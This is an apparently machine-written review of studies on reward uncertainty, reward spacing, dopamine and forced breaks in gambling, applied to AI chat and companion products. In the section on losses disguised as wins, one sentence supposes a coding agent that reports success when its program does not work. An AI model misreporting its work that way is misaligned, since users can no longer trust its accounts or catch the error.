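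Unpredictable rewards also have effects that outlast the training. Zack and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats poked their noses into a hole to get saccharin, which came after a fixed number of pokes for some rats and a varying number for others. The rats in the varying group later made riskier choices in a gambling task designed for rats. They also moved around more after a dose of amphetamine, which researchers treat as a sign that the brain has become more reactive in its dopamine system. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. A later experiment used the same training and measured dopamine directly. Amphetamine released more dopamine in the rats trained with unpredictable rewards, and those rats took more amphetamine when they could administer it themselves.

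In another experiment, rats learned to associate a lever with food. When the lever was an unreliable signal of food, the rats became more and more interested in the lever itself, progressing from looking at it to sniffing and biting it. Rats given a reliable signal did not show this increase in interest. The researchers had assigned the rats to the two conditions at random, so the uncertainty must have caused the difference.

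All of these experiments compared predictable rewards with unpredictable ones. They did not compare fast rewards with slow ones, or test whether a rat would keep seeking saccharin despite being harmed by it, which would be closer to compulsive use.

### Reward prediction error

A common explanation for the effects of unpredictability is that animals learn from surprise. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward that an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the simplest model, each experience changes the expectation by a fraction of that error:

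V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r is the actual reward and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The table shows six trials with α = 0.5 and an initial expectation of zero. In one case a reward of 1 arrives on every trial, and in the other it arrives on half of them.

| Trial | Predictable reward | Error | New V | Unpredictable reward | Error | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
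| 1 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.13 | 0.94 | 1 | +0.88 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | +0.06 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1 | +0.03 | 0.98 | 1 | +0.72 | 0.64 |

Prediction errors fade when the reward is predictable but continue indefinitely when it is not. Dopamine neurons behave similarly. In Schultz's recordings, they fired in response to fruit juice at first, but not once a signal fully predicted it.

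Zack and colleagues start from Redish's theory that addictive drugs bypass this process because they raise dopamine chemically, however well the user predicts the dose. If a drug always produces an error of at least 0.2 and α is 0.5, every dose adds at least 0.1 to V, so V never levels off.

Gambling provides no such guarantee. In the table, the unpredictable reward produces both positive and negative errors, which cancel out over many trials, so V fluctuates around the average reward of 0.5. Unpredictability can explain why a game keeps surprising people, but the update rule alone does not explain why their desire for it would grow, so an account of gambling addiction needs some further process. Zack and colleagues suggest that repeated uncertainty makes the dopamine system more reactive, and that the stress of missing expected rewards adds to the effect.

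### Dopamine during uncertainty

The best-known evidence for a special effect of uncertainty comes from monkeys. Fiorillo and colleagues taught them that different pictures signalled a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of juice. When the outcome was uncertain, dopamine neurons fired more and more during the wait, most of all at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. Fiorillo's team suggested that similar activity while a slot machine's reels spin could reinforce gambling, in addition to any effect of winning. But the monkeys' anticipatory licking increased with the chance of juice, rather than peaking at 50%.

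The rising activity may also have a different cause. When rats ran through a maze to reach food, their dopamine rose as they got closer, and this did not change as they learned the task. The researchers concluded that the rise was due to nearness to the reward, not uncertainty. However, a later experiment with the same procedure found a sustained signal that increased with the variability of the reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that when mice ran along a virtual hallway for sugar water, their dopamine rose only if the gaps between trials were short. The timing of rewards can therefore change the signal that Fiorillo's team attributed to uncertainty.

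The human evidence is more limited because brain scans of dopamine release are too slow to capture single bets. Zald and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers who won one trial in four, either on every fourth trial or unpredictably. Dopamine rose significantly above baseline only when the wins were unpredictable. In another study, researchers told patients with Parkinson's disease that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving their medication. Dopamine was reliably released only in the 75% group, although a 50% chance is more uncertain.

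People with gambling disorder release more dopamine in response to amphetamine than other people do, and in one study those with the largest response also bet faster on a slot machine. Zack and colleagues see a parallel with the rats trained on unpredictable saccharin. The difference could result from years of gambling, or it could have existed beforehand and made these people more vulnerable.

### The proposal that uncertainty and frequency work together

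Zack and colleagues argue that reward uncertainty is the core feature that allows gambling to become addictive without a drug, and that modern machines intensify its effects. A game can combine uncertainty about whether players will win, when they will win and how much. A product with endless versions of a reward can make each one a surprise. In the monkey experiment, dopamine activity was greatest when the size of the reward also varied.

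The same reasoning could apply to products that involve no stake. An endless feed varies the quality of each item and always offers another version, and personalised recommendations make good items common enough to be worth waiting for but still unpredictable. Reward variability is therefore a plausible mechanism for compulsive use of AI products, but its presence in a product is not evidence that people will use that product compulsively. Zack and colleagues acknowledge that most daily activities involve some uncertainty and are not addictive. They think a person's circumstances, such as large debts or a need to escape from distress, also matter.

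How quickly the uncertainty ends seems to matter. In experiments on incentives, people were more likely to repeat a task, such as running a lap of a track, if each round earned either three or five points than if it always earned five. This happened only when they learned the result immediately after each round. A product that answers at once might therefore encourage repetition more than one that makes people wait, but the experiments measured willingness to do another round, not difficulty in stopping.

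The argument about frequency is more speculative. Experienced gamblers in a laboratory made between 10.5 and 16.6 spins a minute, or about 300 to 500 in half an hour. Zack and colleagues attribute part of the addictive potential of slot machines to the "brute effects of repetition on learning". They also suggest that packing many prediction errors into a short session may sensitise the dopamine system, as intermittent doses of a stimulant do. They offer no experiment that varied the speed of unpredictable rewards and then measured the dopamine system, and they describe their evidence as largely indirect.

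Experiments have shown that unpredictable rewards can change the behaviour and dopamine systems of rats, and that uncertain incentives can make people repeat a task. Three further claims are inferences: that gambling produces the same changes in people, that a higher event frequency makes those changes larger, and that they lead to addiction.

### Learning when rewards are further apart

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* that repetition affects learning less than one might expect. They held thirsty mice in place, played a brief tone and delivered a drop of sugar water about a second later. A mouse had learned the connection when it began to lick between the tone and the water. All groups heard the same tone and got the same reward, but the gap between trials ranged from 30 seconds to an hour,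 depending on the group. The table shows how many pairings of tone and reward each group needed to learn the connection.

| Gap between trials | Average pairings needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total times are the gap multiplied by the number of pairings, so they leave out the time spent on the trials themselves. As the gap grew from 30 seconds to 10 minutes, the number of rewards needed fell 20-fold while the total time hardly changed. The pattern did not hold for a one-hour gap, where the mice needed more than the predicted 1.3 pairings.

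The arithmetic is short. If each reward teaches an amount proportional to the interval before it, a reward after T seconds teaches kT, where k is a constant. An hour contains 3,600 ÷ T rewards, so

learning per hour = kT × (3,600 ÷ T) = 3,600k.

The total amount a mouse learns per hour does not depend on the interval between rewards. A mouse that gets 60 rewards an hour learns one unit from each, and a mouse that gets six learns ten units from each, so both learn 60 units. In the update rule, this is equivalent to making the learning rate, α, proportional to the time between rewards, T. Models usually treat α as fixed when a cue always predicts the reward. If it were fixed, the mice with 60-second gaps should have learned in about a tenth of the time that the mice with 10-minute gaps needed.

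Burke and colleagues tested several other explanations. Having only six trials a day might have made each reward more novel for the mice with 10-minute gaps, but this doesn't seem to explain their faster learning per reward. Mice that had six trials a day with 60-second gaps learned as slowly per reward as those that had 50, even if they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Playing irrelevant tones during the 10-minute gaps made no difference. Giving drops of chocolate milk during the gaps raised the number of pairings needed from about 9 to 12. The researchers would have expected about 27 if every kind of reward counted equally. The interval between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter most, and it would be hard to measure in a product that mixes jokes, compliments and useful answers.

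The researchers also made the reward unpredictable. One group heard the tone every 60 seconds but got sugar water only half the time, so the rewards were two minutes apart on average. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as the mice that got one every time, so they took no longer to learn. The longer interval between rewards fully accounted for this result, with no sign that uncertainty sped up learning further. By the end of training, the mice with unpredictable rewards licked less than half as much in response to the tone, and two of the ten never learned to do so. This differs from the response of the rats that bit their lever, although licking in anticipation and approaching a signal are different behaviours.

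Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after far fewer rewards when the rewards were further apart. Longer gaps eventually produced larger responses as well, reaching 31% of the maximum response to the reward itself with 60-second gaps, 47% with 10-minute gaps and 98% with one-hour gaps. If a larger response means that a cue is more enticing, widely spaced rewards made the tone more enticing than closely spaced ones did.

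Burke and colleagues explain these results with a model in which learning happens when a reward arrives and the brain updates its estimate of how often the cue came first. When rewards are rare, each update needs more weight for the estimate to cover the same period of time. They also added this rule by hand to a standard prediction-error model, but that model still predicted that spaced rewards would take longer to learn from. If they are right, theories of gambling that rely on accumulated prediction errors need revision.

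The result of the mouse experiment differs from the usual spacing effect, which is behind the familiar advice to space out studying. Vijay Namboodiri, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, that the usual effect implies diminishing returns from closely spaced experiences. In the mouse experiment, the additional experiences had no effect on how much the mice learned in a given time.

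### What the mouse experiment implies for gambling and AI

In the mouse experiment, up to 20 times as many rewards produced no faster learning. This removes the most obvious support for the popular argument that a fast product teaches a habit sooner because it delivers more rewards per hour. *Why are Some Games Addictive* (James et al., 2016), which reports an experiment with a simulated slot machine, had already noted that longer intervals between trials make it easier for animals and people to acquire conditioned behaviour.

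The result may not hold at the speed of a slot machine. A machine that spins every 2.5 seconds and pays on one spin in four delivers a reward about every 10 seconds, three times as often as the fastest schedule that Burke and colleagues tested. Many chatbot conversations, with a message every 30 seconds or so, fall within the tested range.

The mice also had no control over the rewards. They learned that a tone predicted sugar water, whereas a gambler learns that pressing a button may produce a win and can press it again at once. Nor could the mice choose to prolong a session they were enjoying. If a faster product leads people to use it for three hours instead of one, they may learn three times as much, even if they learn no more per hour.

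The most important difference is between learning to expect a reward and compulsively seeking it. The mice needed about an hour and a half to learn what the tone meant, and a person can learn in minutes that a slot machine sometimes pays, but compulsive use develops later. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* (2025) describes a progression from having access to gambling, to starting, to gambling more, to continuing despite the adverse effects. It also notes a lack of large studies that follow people through the early stages. The mouse experiment is relevant to how people learn to expect a reward, but it provides no evidence about why some people cannot stop. Speed could still contribute to compulsive use, for example by removing pauses or increasing losses.

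### Why fast-acting drugs are a different case

Drugs seem to offer a strong argument that speed is dangerous, because the faster a drug reaches the brain, the greater its potential for addiction. Manza, Tomasi and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* that cocaine reaches its peak effect after 1.4 minutes when smoked, 3.1 minutes when injected and 14.6 minutes when snorted, and that users get the greatest high from smoking it. People who smoke or inject drugs also tend to develop more severe addictions than those who swallow or snort them. But severe addiction may lead people to use faster methods, so experiments are needed here as well.

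Manza and colleagues gave 20 healthy adults the stimulant methylphenidate as a pill in one session and as an injection in another, with a placebo in a third. Dopamine increased much faster after the injection, but the overall increase did not differ significantly. Nineteen people reported a high after the injection and 13 after the pill. Only the fast increase activated a circuit linking two regions of the cortex to the dorsal caudate, deep in the brain, and activity in that circuit rose and fell with the high. Participants received only one dose by each route, so the experiment shows that speed affects the immediate experience of a drug but does not show that it causes addiction.

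Speed here means speed of onset, or how quickly one dose takes effect, whereas event frequency is how often rewards are repeated. The two often occur together in gambling, but an experimenter can vary them separately. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011), in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, let rats give themselves the same dose of cocaine over either 5 or 90 seconds. Rats given the 5-second infusion then had to wait 85 seconds before they could get another, so neither group could have more than one every 90 seconds.

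A light came on with each infusion, and the rats could later press a lever just to see the light. After 24 training sessions, both groups pressed this lever more than one that did nothing, and to a similar extent, so faster onset had not made the light more rewarding. Samaha and colleagues also reviewed other experiments in which rats became more motivated to take cocaine when it entered the blood quickly, so they concluded that fast delivery probably promotes addiction in some other way.

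For an AI product, the nearest equivalent of onset speed is the delay between a request and a reply. Cutting this delay from ten seconds to two also lets more exchanges fit into an hour, so a simple comparison of the two versions could not separate the effect of onset speed from that of repetition. The British speed limits for online slots apply only to repetition, so the drug findings do not directly support them. Those findings depend on a chemical that raises dopamine for many minutes, which no chatbot reply does, and the delays they compare differ by minutes, not seconds.

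Drug experiments on rats give a further reason for caution about the comparison that Zack and colleagues draw between rapid gambling and intermittent dosing. According to Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, rats show more addiction-like behaviour with intermittent access, in which they take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them, than with continuous access for six hours or more a day. The comparison could therefore suggest that rapid gambling is either more or less addictive. Over a whole week, a gambling session resembles a binge, but spins every few seconds within the session have little in common with a schedule that depends on pauses.

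### Wanting and liking

Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitisation theory explains how people can become addicted to something without enjoying it more. The theory separates wanting, the motivation to get a reward, from liking, the pleasure the reward gives, and holds that dopamine mainly produces wanting. Repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes vulnerable people's dopamine systems more reactive to anything they associate with the drug. Seeing a syringe or visiting a familiar bar can then trigger an intense urge, even years after they last used the drug and even if they no longer expect to enjoy it much.

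The distinction began with a surprising experiment, described by Robinson and Berridge, on rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas. They would not eat or drink voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the normal facial signs of pleasure. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they did not appear to enjoy it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked milkshakes.

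People can become addicted to something without liking it less. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So a person may be using a product compulsively even if they still enjoy it.

Robinson and Berridge contrast this account with theories of addiction as habit. Habit can explain why someone lights a cigarette without thinking, but not why people go to great lengths to find money and a drug supplier. Doing that means solving new problems every day, which suggests strong motivation. If that is right, even proof that fast rewards create habits would not show that the rewards create addictions.

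The theory originally covered only drugs. Robinson and Berridge now believe that some people may become sensitised in a similar way through behaviours such as gambling. They cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers respond strongly to images and other reminders of gambling, and experiments in which uncertain rewards sensitised the dopamine systems of animals. They also point to patients with Parkinson's disease who develop compulsive gambling or shopping after starting medication that stimulates dopamine receptors. These cases are good evidence that excess dopamine activity can cause compulsive behaviour, but the stimulation came from a drug. The scans don't show whether the strong response came before or after the gambling problem.

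The theory doesn't require rewards to come quickly. Its main conditions are repetition, pauses between bouts and individual vulnerability. Most people who use even highly addictive drugs don't meet all of these conditions. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

To apply the theory to a product that involves neither drugs nor money, researchers would need to ask users repeatedly, in separate questions, how much they want to use it and how much they enjoy it, because visits could increase for either reason. Gunschera et al. (2026) have begun to do this for social media. If desire grew while enjoyment stayed the same, that would be a warning sign however quickly the product responded, and a more convincing one if the same people were also trying to cut down.

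## Pauses, absorption and misleading signs of success

A fast product could be harder to stop using than a slow one, even if people wanted both equally. A stopping cue is a pause, ending or signal that prompts a person to decide whether to continue, such as the credits of a film or the last page of a chapter. The end of a slot machine spin could be a stopping cue, but a player who presses the button again within a second has had little time to decide. Players may also be too absorbed to remember that they meant to leave, or may stay because the machine's lights and sounds make them think they are doing better than they are.

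### Speed and the ability to hold back

Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020) tested the first of these possibilities in the Nottingham Trent University experiment on self-control, reported in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*. The 50 participants gambled at least once a month and had never had a gambling problem. Each received £20, played five versions of a simulated slot machine and kept whatever money was left.

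Players pressed the space bar to spin. For the first 30 spins of each version, an on-screen button was always green. During the next 60 spins, it turned red 12 times, and players had to avoid pressing the bar until the machine spun by itself. Two of the versions had a quick 1.5-second spin followed by a compulsory pause. In the table, an error means pressing the bar while the button was red. Players gave the ratings on scales from 1 to 9.

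| Seconds per spin | Pause included | Errors | Excitement | Enjoyment | Sense of self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 34.2% | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 3 | None | 24.5% | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 seconds | 19.5% | 4.9 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 4.5 | None | 13.3% | 3.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 4.5 | 3 seconds | 25.5% | 5.4 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Without pauses, players made about four errors in 12 at the fastest speed and fewer than two at the slowest. They didn't seem to notice the difference, since their ratings of their self-control hardly changed with speed. They may have thought the self-control question was about how much time or money they were spending, which the experiment controlled. At the two slower speeds, they also became more careful once red buttons started to appear, taking longer over each press. At the fastest speed, this change was too small to be statistically significant.

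These speeds are closer to real ones than they look. The three versions without pauses lasted about 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 minutes for 90 spins. That works out to one spin roughly every 2.3, 3.7 and 5 seconds, including the time players took to press, which is about the same range as the British minimum intervals.

Harris and colleagues concluded that the pauses did not help, contrary to what they had expected. At three seconds per spin, a pause produced slightly fewer errors than a longer spin, but the difference was not significant. At 4.5 seconds, the pause nearly doubled the errors. Players were also more excited and enjoyed the game less, which suggests that the wait frustrated them. However, these comparisons are between games of the same overall speed. Adding a 1.5-second pause to the fastest game cut errors from 34.2% to 19.5%, so a short pause can help if it makes the game slower overall.

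The experiment measured control over a finger movement, which is quite different from deciding to stop gambling. Players had to finish all 90 spins, and the machine spun even when they correctly held back, so restraint neither saved money nor ended the game.

Hurrying also makes people careless at many tasks, so the result may have little to do with gambling. *Do shorter inter‐stimulus intervals in the go/no‐go task enable better assessment* describes careless errors as a common measure of response inhibition, the ability to suppress a movement one is ready to make. Researchers can produce more of these errors by putting people under time pressure, as they did for *Placebo Analgesia Affects Brain Correlates of Error Processing*, which used a task without gambling. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, which also didn't involve gambling,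 people responded faster and made more errors when a larger share of the trials called for a response.

Harris and colleagues partly answered this objection. At the fastest speed, players who felt more excited made more errors, and their quicker reactions did not explain the extra errors. But excitement isn't unique to gambling, and nobody did the same red-and-green task at the same speeds without a slot machine, so it's unclear how much the gambling added.

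Every version of the experiment used real money, so the experiment alone cannot show whether the effect depends on money. If speed makes people error-prone at everything, the effect doesn't require money and probably extends to chatbots and feeds. But an effect that general would not explain much about compulsion, because fast typing and table tennis also make people error-prone, and few people become unable to stop doing them.

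### Forced pauses between bets

Thompson and Corr (2013), in *A Feedback-Response Pause Normalises Response Perseveration Deficits in Pathological Gamblers*, tested a longer pause in a game that players could quit at any time. They recruited 42 people at a betting shop in Swansea whose questionnaire scores indicated pathological gambling, and compared them with 39 people from the general public. The game used a deck of 100 cards, in which each picture card won $10 of play money and each number card lost $10. Nine of the first ten cards were winners, then eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten, so the best time to quit was about halfway through. In one version players could draw the next card at once, and in the other they had to wait five seconds.

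The pause clearly reduced the number of cards that both groups drew. The gamblers drew an average of 74.8 cards without it and 40.2 with it, while the comparison group drew 64.1 and 39.3. With the pause, both groups left close to the best time. Thompson and Corr conclude that the pause removed the gamblers' particular difficulty in stopping, but the evidence for that is mixed. The pause improved the gamblers' winnings significantly more than the comparison group's, but the difference in cards drawn fell just short of significance.

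*Pause for thought* (Corr and Thompson, 2014) reported almost the same result for 42 volunteers without gambling problems, who drew 65.8 cards on average without the pause and 39.6 with it. This evidence may not be fully independent, because these volunteers also came from Swansea and their averages are very close to those of the earlier comparison group.

The pause was meant to give people time to notice that their luck was changing, but Harris and Griffiths point out that it may simply have made the game less enjoyable. The response times support their doubt. Gamblers took about 1.7 seconds to draw each card in the ordinary version and 0.8 seconds after each five-second wait. At that pace, they spent around two minutes on 75 cards without pauses and almost four minutes on 40 cards with them. Someone who quit out of boredom after four minutes would have stopped at about the right time without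 noticing any change in their luck.

If people did use the pause to reflect, they could have noticed that the odds in the card game were getting steadily worse. A slot machine's odds stay constant, so a pause can remind players how much they have lost, but there is no turning point for them to notice.

In a different experiment, longer gaps between turns made some players persist. James and colleagues let players of a simulated slot machine choose on each turn whether to bet 3p or skip. Depending on the group, 30% or 70% of bets won, and the gap between turns was 3 or 10 seconds. Once players had won £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning. Among players used to winning 30% of bets, the more realistic condition, those with 10-second gaps kept betting for longer. Skipping a turn did not end the session any sooner, so a bored player had little reason to skip. Slowing a game may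 discourage people mainly when they are free to do something else.

Every participant in the card experiments received £15 regardless of the result, so no one's money was at risk. Corr and Thompson had told their volunteers, falsely, that the payment would depend on how well they did. A pause can therefore affect play when no money is at risk, but the effect may require players to believe that something is at stake.

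### Breaks during real gambling

Some gambling operators interrupt long sessions. In Norway, the state operator Norsk Tipping imposed a 90-second break on online customers after an hour of continuous play. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues randomly assigned customers to breaks of different lengths and recorded when they returned (*The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, 2021). Over five weeks, 21,129 people triggered 156,989 breaks.

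Half of the players were betting again within 0.6 minutes after a 90-second break ended. The median delay was 1.6 minutes after a five-minute break and 6.5 minutes after a 15-minute break, and after a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, players stayed away for at least another 40 minutes. Longer breaks did not change how much people bet in the hour after they came back. Telling players how much they had won or lost that day made no clear difference to when they returned.

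This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies provide, because the players were real customers whose breaks were assigned at random. However, a follow-up study, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), found that little of the effect remained once everyone went back to 90-second breaks, and that it remained mainly among people who had been through many long breaks. Norsk Tipping also limited customers' monthly losses, so the results may not apply to operators that let people lose more.

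A much longer break had a larger immediate effect in Britain. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined an online casino company that began to block customers for an hour after their tenth deposit of the day. Before the change, 73% of customers who reached ten deposits made another that day, compared with 32% afterwards. The share who deposited again the next day went from 58% to 59%, and the share who placed a bet the next day rose from 66% to 71%. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, and a break that began after 11 p.m. automatically prevented any more deposits that day. Even so, the same-day effect is too large to dismiss, and it matters to someone who might otherwise lose a month's rent in an evening, even if they gamble again the next day.

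Breaks could also backfire by making people impatient to resume. Hopfgartner and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had no break or a break of three or eight minutes. Students craved the game more after longer breaks. The Norwegian players did not bet more after longer breaks, which is some reassurance, but nobody asked them about craving.

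A message without an enforced break stops very few gamblers. According to Auer and Griffiths, fewer than 1% of online gamblers stopped when a simple pop-up appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games. A redesigned message, which compared players with others and suggested setting a limit, more than doubled the rate but still stopped fewer than 2%. If people can dismiss a stopping cue with a click, they may soon do so out of habit.

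Other features let players remove pauses themselves. On some slot machines, pressing a button while the reels are turning stops them early, although the result is already fixed. *Why do slot machine gamblers use stopping devices* (Chu, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues, 2018) cites field timings in which stopping the reels early cut each spin from 3 seconds to 1.5. In the paper's own laboratory experiment on a real machine, people also started the next spin sooner after using the button. Those who thought the button could influence the result used it no more than the others, so speed may be part of its appeal. Jonsson and colleagues note that problem gamblers and heavy gamblers use auto-play more than other people do, which could be because auto-play suits them or because it makes them gamble more.

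The Norwegian break depended only on how long a person had been playing, so a product without stakes could use the same rule. Its effect might be weaker or stronger there, because a losing gambler has a financial reason to reconsider during the break but also a reason to hurry back and recover the money.

### The machine zone

Some slot machine players describe a trance-like state in which they are aware of nothing except the game. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who studied machine gamblers in Las Vegas, made the state widely known as the "machine zone". In her account, heavily involved players play to stay in the zone and are no longer trying to win. Money is mainly what allows them to continue. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* compares the zone to flow, the effortless concentration people may feel while playing music or climbing. Some researchers call the gambling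 version "dark flow" because players may spend more time or money than they planned.

A fast game seems well suited to producing this state because the next event arrives before the player's attention can wander. *Key Issues in Product-Based Harm Minimisation* (Parke, Parke and Blaszczynski, 2016) reports that problem gamblers are more likely than others to play to relax, escape or change their mood, and that fast, continuous games meet this need best.

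Harris and colleagues found the opposite relationship with speed in their experiment. After each version, they asked players how often they had felt, for example, as if in a trance. On a scale from 5 to 25, the average was 6.5 at the fastest speed and 9.8 at the slowest. All the scores were low, and the slowest version lasted about twice as long, which gave players more time to drift off. The result doesn't show that slow games are more absorbing, but it doesn't support the idea that fast ones are either.

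Questionnaires rely on people's memory of a state in which they were supposedly unaware of themselves, so some researchers have tried to measure absorption through behaviour. Diskin and Hodgins asked people to respond to a light while they played a video lottery terminal. *A Systematic Review of Attentional Bias in Problem Gambling* reports that 12 problem gamblers were much slower to respond than 11 occasional gamblers, by 1.18 standard deviations. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 30 people and also measured how fast each person responded when not playing. The overall difference shrank to almost nothing, 0.05 standard deviations.

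Another study tested whether absorbed players stop noticing the results of their bets. Players usually wait longer to bet again after a win than after a loss. If absorption dulled their attention, this difference should be smaller among the most absorbed players. *Post-reinforcement pauses during slot machine gambling are moderated by immersion* (2024) reports that among 53 experienced players on a real slot machine, the most absorbed paused longer after wins and did not play faster overall. They may have lost track of the room or the time, but they were still following the game closely.

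Researchers have also tested whether changing a slot machine's design affects players' absorption. In *Effects of Audiovisual Cues on Game Immersion during Simulated Slot Machine Gambling*, Arshad, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) had 156 students play a realistic slot machine with three levels of light and sound. Immersion was highest at the middle level and significantly higher there than at the lowest. Design can therefore influence absorption, although more stimulation does not always increase it. Students with more severe gambling problems reported more immersion across the experiment. At the middle level, students with more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress also reported more immersion.

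The last finding could mean that absorption leads to gambling problems or that unhappy people look for an absorbing activity. Both could be true of the same person, who might start playing to escape worries and then play more because of gambling debts. *Short-term cognitive impacts of electronic gaming machines* describes the research on immersion and escape as mixed. These experiments covered short periods of play, so they cannot show which came first. To find out, researchers would have to measure distress and absorption in new players and see which better predicted later problems.

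People can become absorbed without staking money, as they do in novels and video games. Gamblers also pay for the time they spend absorbed, and the stake may add some of the tension that holds their attention. With a free product, people lose time, which may be harmless or serious depending on what they neglect.

### Losses disguised as wins

Suppose a slot machine player bets £1 by staking 5p on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 50p. The player has lost 50p, but the machine lights up and plays music as if they had won. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. British rules now ban celebratory effects for such returns in online slots.

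Losses disguised as wins can be more common than real wins. One game in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect* produced 40 wins, 63 losses disguised as wins and 197 ordinary losses in 300 spins. A player who counted every celebration as a win would think 34% of spins had won, when 13% had.

Players make this mistake, at least in the laboratory. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that they overestimated how often they had won and that winning sounds increased the error. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sound of disguised losses with a negative one. The time players waited before the next spin then became closer to their wait after ordinary losses. Their estimates of how often they had won also fell, but only under some conditions. Disguised losses may also influence which machine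 people play, according to a study of 32 students by Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

It is less certain that regular gamblers are fooled by losses disguised as wins. Parke and colleagues noted in 2016 that studies in more realistic settings had not found that players mistook these losses for wins. The 2024 study of immersion provides some evidence that experienced players respond to them as rewards. On a real machine, these players waited longer after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and the most immersed waited longest. But a longer wait doesn't show what a player believes, since people can enjoy a burst of music while knowing that they have lost 50p.

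Speed could make the error harder to correct. To recognise a disguised loss, a player has to compare the payout with the stake or check the balance before the next spin. If 21% of spins are disguised losses, as in the game above, a player who spins every 2.5 seconds will get about 300 of them an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Few people would check them all, and someone who relies on a general impression will remember hearing the winning music often. But quick play also drains the balance faster, so a player who glances at it occasionally might notice sooner that they are losing money.

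None of these experiments varied the speed of the game to see whether the error grew. Harris and colleagues did vary the speed, but their machine had a single line and they didn't ask players how often they had won. A straightforward test would be to show two groups the same sequence of results at different speeds, give both groups the same chance to see the balance, and ask everyone to estimate their wins.

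Losses disguised as wins depend more on money than the other two ways in which a fast game might weaken the decision to stop, because they require a stake that exceeds the payout. But a product can present a result as a success when it leaves the user worse off, even if no money is at stake. A coding agent that reports success when its program doesn't work would be one example, although the user can't expose the error as a gambler can, by subtracting the stake from the payout.

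## AI companions

When no money is at stake, fast replies from an AI companion could contribute to compulsive use only through other means, such as unpredictable rewards or too little time to decide whether to stop. Companions also offer the feeling of a relationship, which slot machines do not, and recent experiments have studied that feeling far more than reply speed.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had sought company, conversation or emotional support from an AI system during the previous year, with 8% doing so every week and 4% every day. Of these users, 68% had turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% to apps designed for companionship. Such conversations are still a small share of the assistants' use. Zhao, Wang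 and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

### One exchange with a companion

The user writes a message, waits, reads the reply, reacts to it and writes again. Only the wait is reliably short. The emotional effect may take far longer, for example if the user has asked for advice about a divorce. Nothing marks the end of an exchange the way a slot machine's stopped reels mark the end of a spin. Shen and colleagues argue that chatbots lack natural stopping cues and that each validating reply encourages the next message.

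Replies are unpredictable because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a dull answer one time and a touching one the next. Many apps have a button that replaces a reply with a new one. Pressing it is the closest thing in companion chat to playing a slot machine, because the user writes nothing and gets a result of unknown quality. If each reply has a one-in-five chance of being satisfying, a user will need five attempts on average, but about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) the first ten will all disappoint. A user who waits three seconds for each reply and glances at it for two sees 720 replies an hour, which matches the event rate of a slot machine with a five-second interval. None of the trials described below tested this feature.

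Some apps also send unsolicited messages. An earlier analysis of chatbot interfaces, which Shen and colleagues cite, lists notifications among the features that might encourage addiction, along with varying replies and their immediate appearance on screen. A notification may bring someone back to the app, but this has little to do with event frequency, because hours may have passed since the last conversation. In the mouse experiment by Burke and colleagues, the tone produced a larger dopamine response when rewards were further apart, so an occasional message could conceivably be more enticing than a steady stream.

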